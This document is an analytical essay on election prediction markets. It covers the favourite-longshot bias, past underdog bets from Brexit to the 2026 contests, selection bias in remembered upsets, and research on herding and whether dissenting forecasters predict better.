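Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market of 100 traders who received noisy information, then added one rich trader who never changed a mistaken opinion. Once the price settled, its error equaled the rich trader's share of all the money multiplied by the size of the mistake. A trader with 40 percent of the money who overrates a candidate by 10 points pushes the price 4 points too high. They concluded that a trader needs about 40 percent of the money to cause a meaningful error.

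A trader with a more extreme opinion needs a smaller share of the money to move the price by the same amount. By the same formula, someone certain of a Trump victory could have raised the price from 54 cents to 60 with about 13 percent of the money. This assumes that 54 cents was the right price and that real traders behave like simulated ones, so it shows only that Alexander's account is plausible.

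The simulation also tested herding by having the other traders move their own estimates toward the market price. Mild or moderate herding made little difference to how fast the price recovered from a shock. When the traders ignored their own information and relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and sometimes swung too far the other way. In this model, then, herding noticeably prolonged a pricing error only when traders copied the price almost completely.

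Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) replied that Theo had moved the market toward accuracy. He had also correctly bet that Trump would win the popular vote, which many observers thought unlikely. The second win adds a little evidence, but less than it seems to, because a candidate who wins the popular vote is already likely to win the presidency. One election can't show whether 60 was more accurate than 54. Theo was one of many people with intelligent arguments, half of whom argued for the other side.

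### Do markets overprice underdogs?

Many betting markets have a favourite-longshot bias, which means that unlikely outcomes are priced too high and likely ones too low. When a contract is cheap, even a small pricing error can lose its buyers a large share of their money. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that pays out 3 percent of the time. Its price is only 2 cents too high, but its buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average. A 95-cent contract that pays out 98 percent of the time earns its buyers about 3 percent on average.

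Economists have several explanations for why underdogs can be overpriced. Traders may overestimate small chances. If they don't much mind risk, they may also bet heavily when their estimates differ only slightly from the price, which moves the price toward 50 cents, as in Manski's model. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that very cautious traders can produce the opposite bias, with underdogs underpriced, so we can't predict from theory alone which bias a market will have.

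Another cause is the cost of tying up money. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, considered traders who earn no interest on their stakes and want a 10 percent expected return for waiting a year. If the favourite costs 80 cents, such a trader will buy it only if they think its chance is above 88 percent. They will buy the underdog, at 20 cents, only if they think its chance is above 22 percent, which puts the favourite's below 78 percent. Someone who thinks the favourite has an 85 percent chance stays out, even though they think 80 cents is too low. More of the favourite's supporters drop out than the underdog's, so the favourite's price falls.

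Page and Clemen tested this on 1,787 markets with more than 500,000 transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before a market closed, but favourites were too cheap and underdogs too expensive when the event was far away. Traders could profit from the bias only if they didn't mind waiting for their money. Reluctance to wait can hardly have affected the price of Trump contracts on the eve of the 2016 election, when the wait was only a day.

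For political markets in particular, the evidence mostly shows the ordinary bias:

- On the Iowa market, earlier researchers whom Bürgi and colleagues cite found no favourite-longshot bias. Erikson and Wlezien's results suggest that traders there did overrate trailing candidates, but from only four elections.
- On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in nearly every category. In politics it pointed the same way, but it was small enough to be chance. Across all subjects, it was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.
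- On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that political contracts bought for under 10 cents lost 16 percent on average when every contract counted equally. When every dollar counted equally, they lost 46 percent. Contracts bought for 90 cents or more gained between 1 and 1.4 percent.

In the Polymarket study of 588 million trades, cheap contracts across all subjects lost 6.3 percent when each contract counted equally but gained 4.1 percent when each event did. An event such as a presidential election can include a separate contract for each candidate, and events with many contracts had the worst returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that experienced traders who bought cheap contracts lost money too. The bias also varied by subject, and cheap sports contracts made money on average, though those gains could be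 due to chance.

An 18-cent contract is outside the under-10-cent group, so studies of the whole price range matter more for 2016. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses across all subjects were greatest at around 20 to 25 cents. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were too close to 50 cents on both exchanges. Le measured this with a slope that is 1 when prices are well calibrated and higher when they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the slope for political trades was 1.48 between 12 and 24 hours before a contract closed and 1.83 between two days and a month before.

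The table shows the chances of four underdogs, calculated by dividing each one's price by the price of the opposite side, raising the result to the power of the slope and converting those odds to a percentage. The calculation leaves out a second correction that Le also estimated.

| Price of the underdog | Chance implied 12 to 24 hours before closing | Chance implied 2 days to a month before |
|---|---|---|
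| 10 cents | 4% | 2% |
| 18 cents | 10% | 6% |
| 30 cents | 22% | 17% |
| 40 cents | 35% | 32% |

On these figures, someone who repeatedly bought 18-cent contracts on political underdogs the day before the markets closed would lose an average of about 8 cents per contract, or more than 40 percent of their stake, before fees. Fees explain little of the bias. Le calculated that they averaged about 1.2 cents per contract in politics and were similar in other subjects, where prices were much better calibrated.

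The table probably overstates how much we know. Le's political data from Kalshi come from 6,609 contracts but only about 850 events, and many of those events depended on the same national swing. If Trump is at 62 cents in 2024 and wins, every contract that depended on his victory makes the market look too cautious. Le accounted for correlation between contracts in the same event, but not between separate events decided on the same night. Large trades also raise the slopes, which averaged 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts on Kalshi, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract.

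The political prices were informative despite their poor calibration. They differed from the actual frequencies by almost 12 points on average, compared with about 2 points or less in the other five subjects that Le studied. Yet they had the best Brier score of the six, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, because they separated likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. A reader could have improved them by raising the probabilities of favourites and lowering those of underdogs.

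Kalshi did not exist in 2016, and Betfair has different traders and rules, so a 10 percent chance from Le's table is not an estimate of Trump's true chance. But these records give no general reason to think that election markets underprice underdogs, and several reasons to suspect that they overprice them. Buying Trump at 18 cents merely because he was the underdog was a strategy that has usually lost money in political markets. A sound case for the bet had to rest on something particular to 2016, such as the unusually large number of undecided voters or the risk of the same polling error in several Midwestern states.

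## How have bets against the favourite fared in other elections?

In the elections that people remember, betting against the favourite has often paid very well. If the underdog wins, a dollar spent on contracts at 18 cents makes a profit of $4.56, and a dollar spent at 40 cents makes $1.50. Unless otherwise stated, the profits below exclude fees and "consensus" means the market price.

### Trump's nomination and Brexit

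The consensus against Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries was strongest among forecasters and commentators. Silver had no statistical model for the nomination, but he published several estimates of Trump's chances. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* quotes his list: 2 percent in August 2015, 5 percent in September, 6 percent in November, about 7 percent in early December and 12 to 13 percent in early January.

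The case for Trump winning the nomination was that he led almost every poll for six months. Silver's site gave a lot of weight to endorsements from party figures, which had predicted earlier nominations well. Silver later concluded that history did make Trump an underdog, but that there had been too few past nominations to justify such a low probability. He also warned against overcorrecting after one surprise.

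A dollar bet on Trump's nomination would have made $49 at 2 cents and $6.69 at 13 cents. But the 2 and 13 cents were Silver's estimates of his chances, not market prices, so a tally shouldn't count the nomination as a 50-to-1 winner.

In the week before Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the market price of Leave stayed at about 25 percent, according to an article in Slate, although polls favoured Leave until the last day, when they switched to Remain. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, gave Leave a 23 percent chance. Leave won by 52 to 48, and a dollar bet on it at 25 cents made a profit of $3.

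The article, written between the referendum and the US election, blamed a feedback loop. British polls had recently been badly wrong, so informed people looked to the markets instead. Traders then assumed the existing price was right and gave new polls too little weight. Some pollsters even doubted their own Leave majorities because the markets favoured Remain. The article advised bettors to trade on the news when a price looks too stable.

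This explanation resembles an information cascade and is plausible, but the polls did turn to Remain at the end, and traders had good reason to distrust polls. The superforecasters' estimate isn't conclusive, because they could also see the market price. Anyone who trusted them would not have bought Leave, which they valued at 2 cents below the market price.

### 2020: betting on the favourite

In October 2020, most people who disagreed with the market thought it underrated the favourite. Shares in a Joe Biden win cost 65 or 66 cents on PredictIt, while Silver's model gave him an 87 percent chance. *Bet On Biden*, a post on LessWrong, argued that anyone who found Silver credible couldn't put Biden's chances much below 80 percent and should buy.

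Commenters asked why other traders hadn't already pushed the price up. Betfair alone had matched about $180 million in bets on the race, and Silver's forecast was public. Fees were part of the reason. PredictIt took 10 percent of any winnings and another 5 percent of withdrawals, so a dollar spent at 65 cents would return $1.41 if Biden won, compared with $1.54 without fees. Biden's chance of winning had to be at least 71 percent for a buyer to break even on average. One reader in Germany, who had to bet through an acquaintance, calculated that all the charges raised the effective price to 73.6 cents.

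These costs explain only part of the gap between 65 and 87. PredictIt also limited each person to $850 per contract, so people who trusted the model could not bet much.

Biden won, and the bet paid. The result is limited evidence that the model was accurate, because the polls behind it overstated the Democratic margin by more than in 2016, and only about 43,000 votes across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin separated Biden from an Electoral College tie. The buyers were probably right that 65 cents was too cheap, but one narrow win can't show that 87 percent was the correct probability.

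In the 2020 US presidential election, PredictIt's prices were most wrong after voting had finished. Singh (2022), in *Evidence of Prediction Market Inefficiency From PredictIt's 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Markets*, reports that on the eve of the vote a Trump contract cost 44 cents and a Biden contract 61. Just before midnight on election night, Trump was the favourite at 59 cents and Biden was at 42. A day later, Biden was at 87 and Trump at 19.

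Commentators had warned for weeks that early totals might overstate Trump's support, because more Democrats than Republicans were voting by post and several decisive states would count those ballots late. A person who remembered this and bought Biden at 42 cents made a profit of $1.38 per dollar within weeks. Singh takes the swing as a sign that traders mistook the order of counting for news. That is partly right, but Trump was also beating his polls in Florida that night, which did make his re-election more likely.

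The prices of late November are harder to defend. On 22 November, two days after Georgia certified Biden's victory, a contract on Biden winning the state still cost only 88 cents. The equivalent contract for Michigan, which news organisations had called for him on 4 November, cost 90. If these prices reflected a 10 or 12 percent chance that Trump would overturn the results, a contract on a narrow Trump win should have cost more than one on a landslide, since overturning a couple of states would have been much easier than overturning a dozen. But Singh found that a contract on Trump winning the Electoral College by 280 votes or more cost 8 cents, while one on a win by 10 to 29 votes cost 3. One America News, a channel Trump had recommended, had suggested that he really won by 282, and Singh infers that some traders believed it.

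Traders who knew the price was wrong had little reason to correct it. After PredictIt's charges, a winning Georgia contract bought for 88 cents returned about 94 cents, a gain of less than 7 percent. With the $850 limit, a trader could make at most about $57 on it.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, used an exchange without that limit. In a 2021 blog post, he described spending about $308,000 on contracts that paid if Trump lost, and making about $57,000, or 18 percent. That implies he paid around 84 cents per dollar of payout, though Trump's loss was close to certain. He borrowed against his own cryptocurrency to fund the bet. He attributed the lingering mispricing partly to the technical work that such a bet required and to the cost of locking up so much money for weeks.

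### 2022 and 2024

Before the 2022 midterms, prediction markets put the Republicans' chance of winning the Senate at roughly 70 percent, while poll-based models put it closer to even. Traders had probably learned from 2016 and 2020 to expect Republicans to beat their polls. But the 2022 polls were nearly unbiased, and the Democrats kept the Senate. A dollar bet on the Democrats at 30 cents made a profit of $2.33. Those buyers needed only to trust the published polls more than other traders did.

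In 2024, Polymarket's price put Trump's chance of winning at about 60 percent, while most poll-based forecasts showed a toss-up. Betting against the market favourite meant buying Kamala Harris at 40 cents, and that bet lost. A dollar bet on Trump at 60 cents made a 67-cent profit.

The French trader known as Theo bet an enormous amount on Trump in autumn 2024, against the forecasters. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had commissioned private polls asking people whom they expected their neighbours to vote for. People who won't discuss their own choice can still answer that question and reveal something about the voters around them. He said the results strongly favoured Trump.

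Theo therefore had evidence that the public forecasts lacked. The economist Koleman Strumpf, in Peters, *Betting markets predicted a Trump victory. They were right*, argued more generally that people rarely enter these markets unless they think they have an edge, and that market prices reflected information traditional forecasters didn't have. This fits Theo, but plenty of people who think they have an edge are wrong. Had Harris won, Theo would have lost tens of millions of dollars, and newspapers would have described his poll as eccentric.

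### The upsets of 2026

Prediction markets went into 2026 with a very strong reputation. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, credits Polymarket and Kalshi with forecasting every state correctly in 2024. Several favourites lost over the following months.

The first two were modest surprises. In May, Kalshi gave Representative Thomas Massie about a 75 percent chance of winning his Republican primary in Kentucky, but he lost to Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had endorsed. In June, Kalshi and Polymarket gave the reality-television personality Spencer Pratt about the same chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he finished third. A $1 bet against either man made a profit of about $3.

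The Wisconsin Democratic primary for governor in August was a much bigger shock. Both exchanges gave Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, about a 95 percent chance on the eve of the vote. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied to critics that "5% is not 0%", and Polymarket deleted a post boasting of Hong's 96 percent chance.

A bettor's return on Crowley depended heavily on timing. *Latest Betting Odds Give Francesca Hong A 70% Chance* (Schumacher, 2026) listed his Kalshi price as 23 cents three weeks earlier, when he was trying to revive his campaign after a scandal had forced another candidate out. A dollar bet at that price made a profit of $3.35, compared with $19 at 5 cents. The early buyer also had to hold the contract while it lost more than three quarters of its value.

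Polls also predicted an easy win for Hong, so they gave no reason to buy Crowley at 5 cents. But the day before the vote, *Moderate Democrats Scramble to Block a Socialist From Winning in Wisconsin* (Elliott, 2026) described Crowley as the moderates' best hope. Voters who want to stop a front-runner can quickly unite behind one rival, and earlier polls will miss the shift. This is a decent argument for pricing Crowley at 10 or 15 cents, but hardly one for expecting him to win.

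Two national elections went against the markets on 25 October 2026. In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of a former president, in a runoff. After Bolsonaro won about 47 percent in the first round, Lula's price on Polymarket fell to 13.5 cents (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say*). It was 18.5 cents on voting day (Ncube, 2026, *LatAm and Africa Prediction Markets, Week of 26 Oct*). Lula won by 51.8 percent to 48.2, and a dollar bet on him at the voting-day price made a profit of $4.41.

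Traders had a historical reason to doubt Lula, who was the first candidate since 1989 to win after coming second in the first round. But Brazil had held only seven presidential runoffs before this one. If each second-placed candidate had a one in five chance, the leader would win all seven about a fifth of the time. Traders who relied on this pattern made the same mistake Silver had made about Trump's nomination.

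Polls pointed to a much closer race in Brazil than the markets did. Landymore (2026), in *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*, thought this made the markets' failure worse, but granted that one upset doesn't discredit them, as did The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026).

A trader called FhantomBets said after the result that professionals had put Lula's chance at 30 to 40 percent and that small bettors had inflated Bolsonaro's price. If so, a bet on Lula at 18.5 cents would have nearly doubled the stake on average, but this was an easy claim to make once the result was known. Luke Nolan, a researcher at the investment firm CoinShares, said in EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula’s Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026) that the divide between professionals and small bettors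 could not explain the price by itself.

Serbia held a snap parliamentary election the same day. President Aleksandar Vučić had resigned a month earlier, hoping to return as prime minister (Meduza, *Serbia’s student-backed opposition has defeated Vučić at the ballot box*, 2026). On the eve of the vote, Polymarket gave his party's list a 71.5 percent chance, according to *Serbia Sets 6.45 Million Voters for Sunday* (Cruz, 2026).

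Serbia's final polls disagreed about who was ahead. *Serbia Final Polls Split Before Sunday Vote* (Caldero, 2026) reported that Ipsos had the ruling list 7 points up, while NSPM had the opposition Student List ahead by 2. The students won by 52.7 percent to 39.2 (Rojas, 2026, *Serbia’s Students Celebrate Win in Belgrade*), so Ipsos missed the margin by about 21 points and NSPM by almost 12. A dollar bet on the students at 28.5 cents made a profit of $2.51. With one poll on each side, a price near 70 cents for the ruling list was defensible if traders had reason to trust Ipsos more, but a buyer who trusted NSPM also had evidence for betting on the students.

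### The midterms

The US midterms of 3 November 2026 went largely as the markets had implied. The Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and the statistician Harry Crane says in Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) that traders had favoured them to do so throughout the closing weeks. The Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Ohio, in line with the prices. A contrarian who had bet on the Republicans in those four contests because everyone expected a Democratic wave would have lost every bet.

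In South Carolina, the bet against the favourite won. The Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whose chance of winning was 70 percent on both Kalshi and Polymarket that afternoon. A dollar bet on Andrews at 30 cents made a profit of $2.33. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) noted that Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier, and that neither party thought the seat competitive until the final weeks. The 30 percent chance that traders gave Andrews was therefore already much higher than the state's voting history suggested.

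Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that markets largely did better than late polls at naming the winners of several key races. A New York Times analysis compared markets with full forecasts. According to the extract in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, and pulled ahead only as election day approached and the forecasts and polls became stale.

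### A dollar on every underdog

The table shows the return from betting a dollar on the market underdog in each of these contests, at the last price reported before the result. The exact price does not matter for the four midterm contests that the Republicans lost, because a losing bet costs a dollar at any price.

| Contest | Underdog | Price | Result | Profit or loss on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
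| Brexit referendum, 2016 | Leave | 25 cents | Won | +$3.00 |
| US presidency, 2020 | Trump | 44 cents | Lost | −$1.00 |
| US Senate, 2022 | Democrats | About 30 cents | Won | +$2.33 |
| US presidency, 2024 | Harris | About 40 cents | Lost | −$1.00 |
| Kentucky House primary, 2026 | Gallrein | About 25 cents | Won | +$3.00 |
| Los Angeles mayoral primary, 2026 | Pratt not to advance | About 25 cents | Won | +$3.00 |
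| Wisconsin governor primary, 2026 | Crowley | About 5 cents | Won | +$19.00 |
| Brazilian presidency, 2026 | Lula | 18.5 cents | Won | +$4.41 |
| Serbian parliament, 2026 | Student List | About 28.5 cents | Won | +$2.51 |
| South Carolina Senate seat, 2026 | Andrews | 30 cents | Won | +$2.33 |
| US Senate control, 2026 | Republicans | Under 50 cents | Lost | −$1.00 |
| US House control, 2026 | Republicans | Under 50 cents | Lost | −$1.00 |
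| Texas Senate seat, 2026 | Republican | Under 50 cents | Lost | −$1.00 |
| Ohio Senate seat, 2026 | Republican | Under 50 cents | Lost | −$1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **8 of 14 won** | **+$33.58** |

The fourteen $1 bets made a profit of $33.58, a return of 240 percent. More than half of the profit came from Wisconsin, where a shift of a few thousand votes would have turned a gain of $19 into a loss of $1. The return on the other thirteen bets was 112 percent, which is still very high.

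Three contests are missing because they have no usable market price: Trump's nomination; the contest over Israel's next prime minister, which traders also seem to have got wrong; and the Texas governorship, where headlines called Gina Hinojosa's defeat of Greg Abbott a stunning upset. Adding Trump's 2016 victory at 18 cents would raise the profit by another $4.56.

### Why the famous upsets mislead

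If the prices in the table were right, the ten contests with a known price should have produced between two and three upsets on average, but they produced eight. There is good reason to think the list is not a fair sample. If it were, the result would mean the markets had priced these contests very badly.

People remember elections that the favourite lost. Journalists wrote about Massie, Pratt and Hong in the same article because all three had failed, and nobody publishes a matching article on favourites who won their primaries as expected. Upsets are therefore much more likely to get onto the list, which makes betting against the favourite look more profitable than it is.

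Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage, published shortly before the midterms, that groups together three of these upsets, in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. If the prices were right and the results were unrelated, the chance of all three upsets was about one in 380. But the newspaper chose these three after seeing the results, from a year with hundreds of contests, so we can infer very little about the markets from that figure.

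The profit disappears once contests without upsets, such as the 2024 presidential election, are included. If the markets did favour the winner in every state, as Grigera Naón wrote, a dollar on the underdog in each of the fifty states lost $50 in total. Adding those bets to the table turns the profit of $33.58 into a loss of $16.42, or about 26 cents per dollar staked. If the markets had instead favoured the loser in two close states where the underdog cost 40 cents, the total would still be a loss of about $11.

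One could object that most of those fifty contests were never in doubt, and that nobody would bet on a Democrat in Wyoming. In the seven closest states alone, the bettor would be about $27 ahead. Betting on the underdog therefore makes or loses money depending on which contests count as competitive, and most people decide that after they know which ones were close.

The same difficulty applies to the midterms on a larger scale. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98 percent accurate. If that means that 98 of every 100 favourites won, a bettor who put a dollar on each underdog would have broken even only if the two winners had cost 2 cents each. At 30 cents each, they would have returned less than $7 on the $100 staked. The accuracy figure includes many races that were never close, but someone backing every underdog would have bet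 on those races too.

Choosing the price after the event inflates returns in a similar way. A bet on Lula makes a profit of $4.41 per dollar at the voting-day price and $6.41 at 13.5 cents, and articles about an upset tend to mention the lowest price. Avoiding both problems requires fixing the list of contests and the time of each bet before any results come in. The calibration studies come closer to this because they include every contract on an exchange, and they generally found that buyers of cheap political contracts lost money.

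### Which winners had evidence of their own?

The information available to buyers varied a great deal among the profitable bets. In the Brexit referendum, the 2022 Senate race and the Brazilian election, public polls that the market seemed to discount showed a closer contest than the price implied, or even put the underdog ahead. Trump's lead in the 2016 primary polls was similar evidence. People who bet on Biden in 2020 had both the polls and a model, and Theo paid for polls that nobody else had.

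People who bought Biden contracts after the count had the strongest evidence, because they could read certified results and had to judge only whether courts and legislatures would overturn the outcome. Their profits were among the smallest, at 10 to 20 percent before fees.

The case for betting on the other winners was weaker. In Wisconsin, polls and prices agreed, and a late rally behind Crowley was reason to doubt the 95 percent figure but not to expect him to win. Gallrein had Trump's endorsement, but every trader knew that. Andrews's backers in South Carolina could cite the national mood, but the price already reflected much of it. Some of these buyers may have had good private reasons, but we can't infer that from their winnings.

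A bettor who always moved from the market price toward the polls would have bought Leave, Biden at 61 cents, the Democrats in 2022, Harris and Lula. These five bets would have made $9.38, with only the Harris bet losing. Buying Clinton in 2016, as most poll-based models implied, would have lost another dollar. This record overstates how well the rule would work, since four of the six contests were included because they were surprises.

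The New York Times finding gives a better reason to take the polls seriously, because the analysis covered the whole midterm campaign. If a forecast and a price are equally accurate but make different errors, the best estimate lies somewhere between them, and betting in the forecast's direction should make a little money on average before fees. That may have been the situation for most of the 2026 campaign. In the last days, however, the price reflected news that the forecasts had missed, and a bettor who trusted an old forecast over the price probably had less evidence than the market.

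## Do people who depart from the crowd predict better?

We can learn more from laboratory experiments than from a handful of elections about whether a person's disagreements are worth following, because the experimenter knows how reliable each person's information is and can work out when that person should have gone along with the others.

### Do people follow others too little?

In the usual experiment, as in the earlier example of an information cascade, people take turns guessing which of two answers is right, and each has a private clue. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Wisdom Of Others*, quotes the total as 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people.

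Weizsäcker estimated how often a person in each situation would have been right to go against their own clue. When going against it was more likely to be right, people did so less than half the time. The average person overruled their clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although switching is the better choice once the odds pass even.

Cal, the third reporter in the cascade, faced odds of exactly 2 to 1 that his tip was wrong, so Weizsäcker's average participant would have been undecided in his place. If Cal stuck with his tip, he would be wrong two times in three, but the next reporter would learn something from his prediction. Stubborn people therefore make worse predictions themselves but give better information to those who come after them.

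Hanson suggested that people depart from the crowd because copying others makes them look unsure of their own abilities. He also warned against assuming that looking confident is worth much.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *"Do We Follow Others when We Should?": Comment*, objected to how Weizsäcker measured the reliability of the clues. The experimenters had told participants how reliable the clues were, but he estimated it from the results, where a few unlucky draws could make good clues look bad. For four versions of the experiments, estimates made this way implied that the first person to guess should go against their own clue, although that person had no better information.

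To see how much this mattered, they applied the same method to theoretical players who judged the evidence correctly but sometimes made mistakes when choosing. The method made the more error-prone players appear to switch only when their clue had a 66 percent chance of being wrong. That is close to the 68 percent Weizsäcker reported for real people, so much of the stubbornness he found could have come from the method.

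Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true reliability of the clues on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. By this measure, people switched to following others when their own clue had a 61 percent chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. They followed others 60 percent of the time when they should have. They earned 87 percent of the possible winnings in those cases and 93 percent when they should have trusted their own clue. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any tendency to overvalue one's own clue. The corrected figures are more convincing and show only a mild bias against following others.

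### When following goes too far

Election forecasters publish numbers, and several may read the same earlier forecasts at once. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested how people use overlapping information. Each participant received a private number and had to estimate the sum of all the numbers received so far, including their own.

When people went one at a time, each person only had to add their own number to the previous person's estimate, which already included all the earlier numbers. About 75 percent did this. The rest counted some numbers more than once, which made the estimates slightly worse.

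The task became much harder when four people went at a time. Suppose every private number is 1. The first four people each enter 1. The next four each add the first group's total of 4 to their own number and enter 5. A person in the third group sees four 1s and four 5s, which add up to 24. That is more than the true sum of 8 because each 5 includes the first group's total. To get 8, the person has to add up the 5s and subtract the first group's total three times.

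Few participants made such corrections. Participants adjusted away from an earlier entry in only 35 percent of the clearest cases and 16 percent of all cases that called for it. Later estimates became far too extreme, and participants would have earned substantially more on average by ignoring everyone before them.

Reporters who treated the 2016 models as independent confirmations of a Clinton win made the same mistake. But the correct total in the example is still positive, at 8, so spotting the mistake is no reason to believe the opposite of what the crowd believes.

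### Do forecasters who agree with others do better?

In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues argued that we can find good forecasters before knowing any results by looking for those who agree most with everyone else. Two people answering yes-or-no questions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree on 62 percent of questions with a forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time, but on only 54 percent with one who is right 60 percent of the time.

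Ranking forecasters by how often they agree with another person puts the worse forecaster first if that person is usually wrong. When the other person is right 40 percent of the time, the better forecaster agrees with them on 44 percent of questions and the worse one on 48 percent. The method therefore works only if the people used for comparison are right more than half the time on average.

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also right more often, using 90 members of the Good Judgment Project who had each forecast 94 world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The correlation between agreeing with others and being right was 0.84, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. It was 0.83 for dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer and 0.56 for radiologists reading mammograms. Accurate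 people gave similar answers, while inaccurate people were wrong in many different ways. About 20 to 30 answers per person were enough to tell the two groups apart.

The relationship disappeared on questions that most people got wrong. Most people failed to predict Trump's victory, so the forecasters who usually agreed with the crowd probably failed too. Nobody can know in advance which questions most people will get wrong, and a forecaster who dissents on every question to be right on a few will usually have a poor record. The method can also fail if a group of forecasters all make the same mistakes, as people relying on the same polls might.

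Other signs of skill are stronger. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected more than 40 measures from over 20 papers and sorted them into five types, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- past accuracy
- closeness to the crowd's forecasts and similar comparisons with other forecasters
- behaviour, such as how often people update their forecasts
- results on tests of reasoning and thinking style
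- knowledge and credentials in the subject

When there is time, they recommend having thousands of people answer at least 100 questions over six to nine months and keeping the top 2 percent. Closeness to the crowd is mainly useful when the answers won't be known for years. They also caution that these measures are more useful to organisers looking for good forecasters than to forecasters trying to improve. Someone who copied the crowd's median on every question would look skilled by closeness to the crowd but add nothing to its forecast.

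Another method they describe avoids this problem by measuring how much the crowd's combined forecast improves when it includes a given person. A copier would score about zero. Someone who was often wrong, but for different reasons from everyone else, could score well, so a dissenter can improve the crowd's forecast without predicting better than the crowd.

### Does one great call predict the next?

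In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) described research with Christina Fang on experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. The experts closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Experts who became known for one or two successful contrarian predictions were wrong more often than not.

Their explanation, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarizes it, is that extreme events are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hunch predict them often. Suppose a profession has 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones. When a crash comes, 10 percent of the careful forecasters, or 8 people, have predicted it. The reckless ones predict a crash half the time whatever the evidence, so 10 of them have predicted it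 too. Of the 18 people who called the crash, 10 are reckless, though reckless forecasters make up only a fifth of the profession.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Denrell and Fang, uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, and it reports the same pattern in two laboratory experiments. The result applies most strongly to very unlikely events. Silver's 29 percent for Trump was not an extreme prediction, so Trump's win isn't evidence that Silver was reckless.

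A dissenting forecast also deserves less weight if the forecaster is exaggerating. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) found in *Who herds?* that stock analysts forecasting company earnings exaggerated their differences from the consensus, here the published average forecast. If the consensus was $1.00 a share and an analyst's own information pointed to $1.04, the analyst might publish $1.08. Investors could learn from the direction of the disagreement but should have discounted its size.

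*Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, a later paper, supports the opposite conclusion. Its premise is that as more analysts cover a company, their forecasts will bunch together if they want to match one another and spread apart if they want to stand out. The paper used mergers between brokerage firms as a natural experiment and found strong evidence that analysts had an incentive to herd. The evidence is too divided to justify a standard discount for bold forecasts.

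*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to publish bold forecasts if they had been more accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a larger firm. This fits the idea that people with good reputations risk less by being wrong alone. The finding also means that bold forecasts come disproportionately from people with good records, at least in a profession that tracks accuracy.

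Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, followed 50 professional forecasters of the US economy from 1990 to 2017. Some were persistently further from the consensus forecast than others, and some were persistently more accurate. When Clements corrected each person's forecasts for errors that were predictable from that person's own record, the differences in accuracy shrank considerably, but the persistent differences in disagreement remained. Using information badly therefore did not fully explain habitual dissent.

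### From Brexit to Trump

Forecasts of the Brexit referendum and the US election, two upsets within five months in 2016, can show whether people who were right about one were also better on the other. Of the 1,740 Good Judgment Open members whose forecasts on both could be compared, only 215 had thought Britain was at least somewhat likely to vote to leave the European Union. On 3 November, those 215 gave Trump a 30 percent chance of winning, while the members who had doubted Brexit gave him 15 percent.

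The group that had been right about Brexit did better again, with a Brier score of 0.49 against 0.72 for the doubters. By the likelihood method used earlier, Trump's win favours their forecast over the doubters' by 2 to 1. Unlike the doubters, they would have found Trump contracts worth buying at 18 cents on the eve of the vote, though they still thought he would probably lose.

There are at least two explanations. The 215 may have been better at judging how wrong the polls could be, or they may just have tended to give higher chances to nationalist campaigns, and both such campaigns happened to win. In the second case, their advantage would vanish when such campaigns did badly. Traders who had learned from 2016 to expect Republicans to beat their polls lost money betting on it in 2022. To distinguish skill from a leaning, we would need the same people's forecasts on many unrelated questions,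 including ones where the favourite won.

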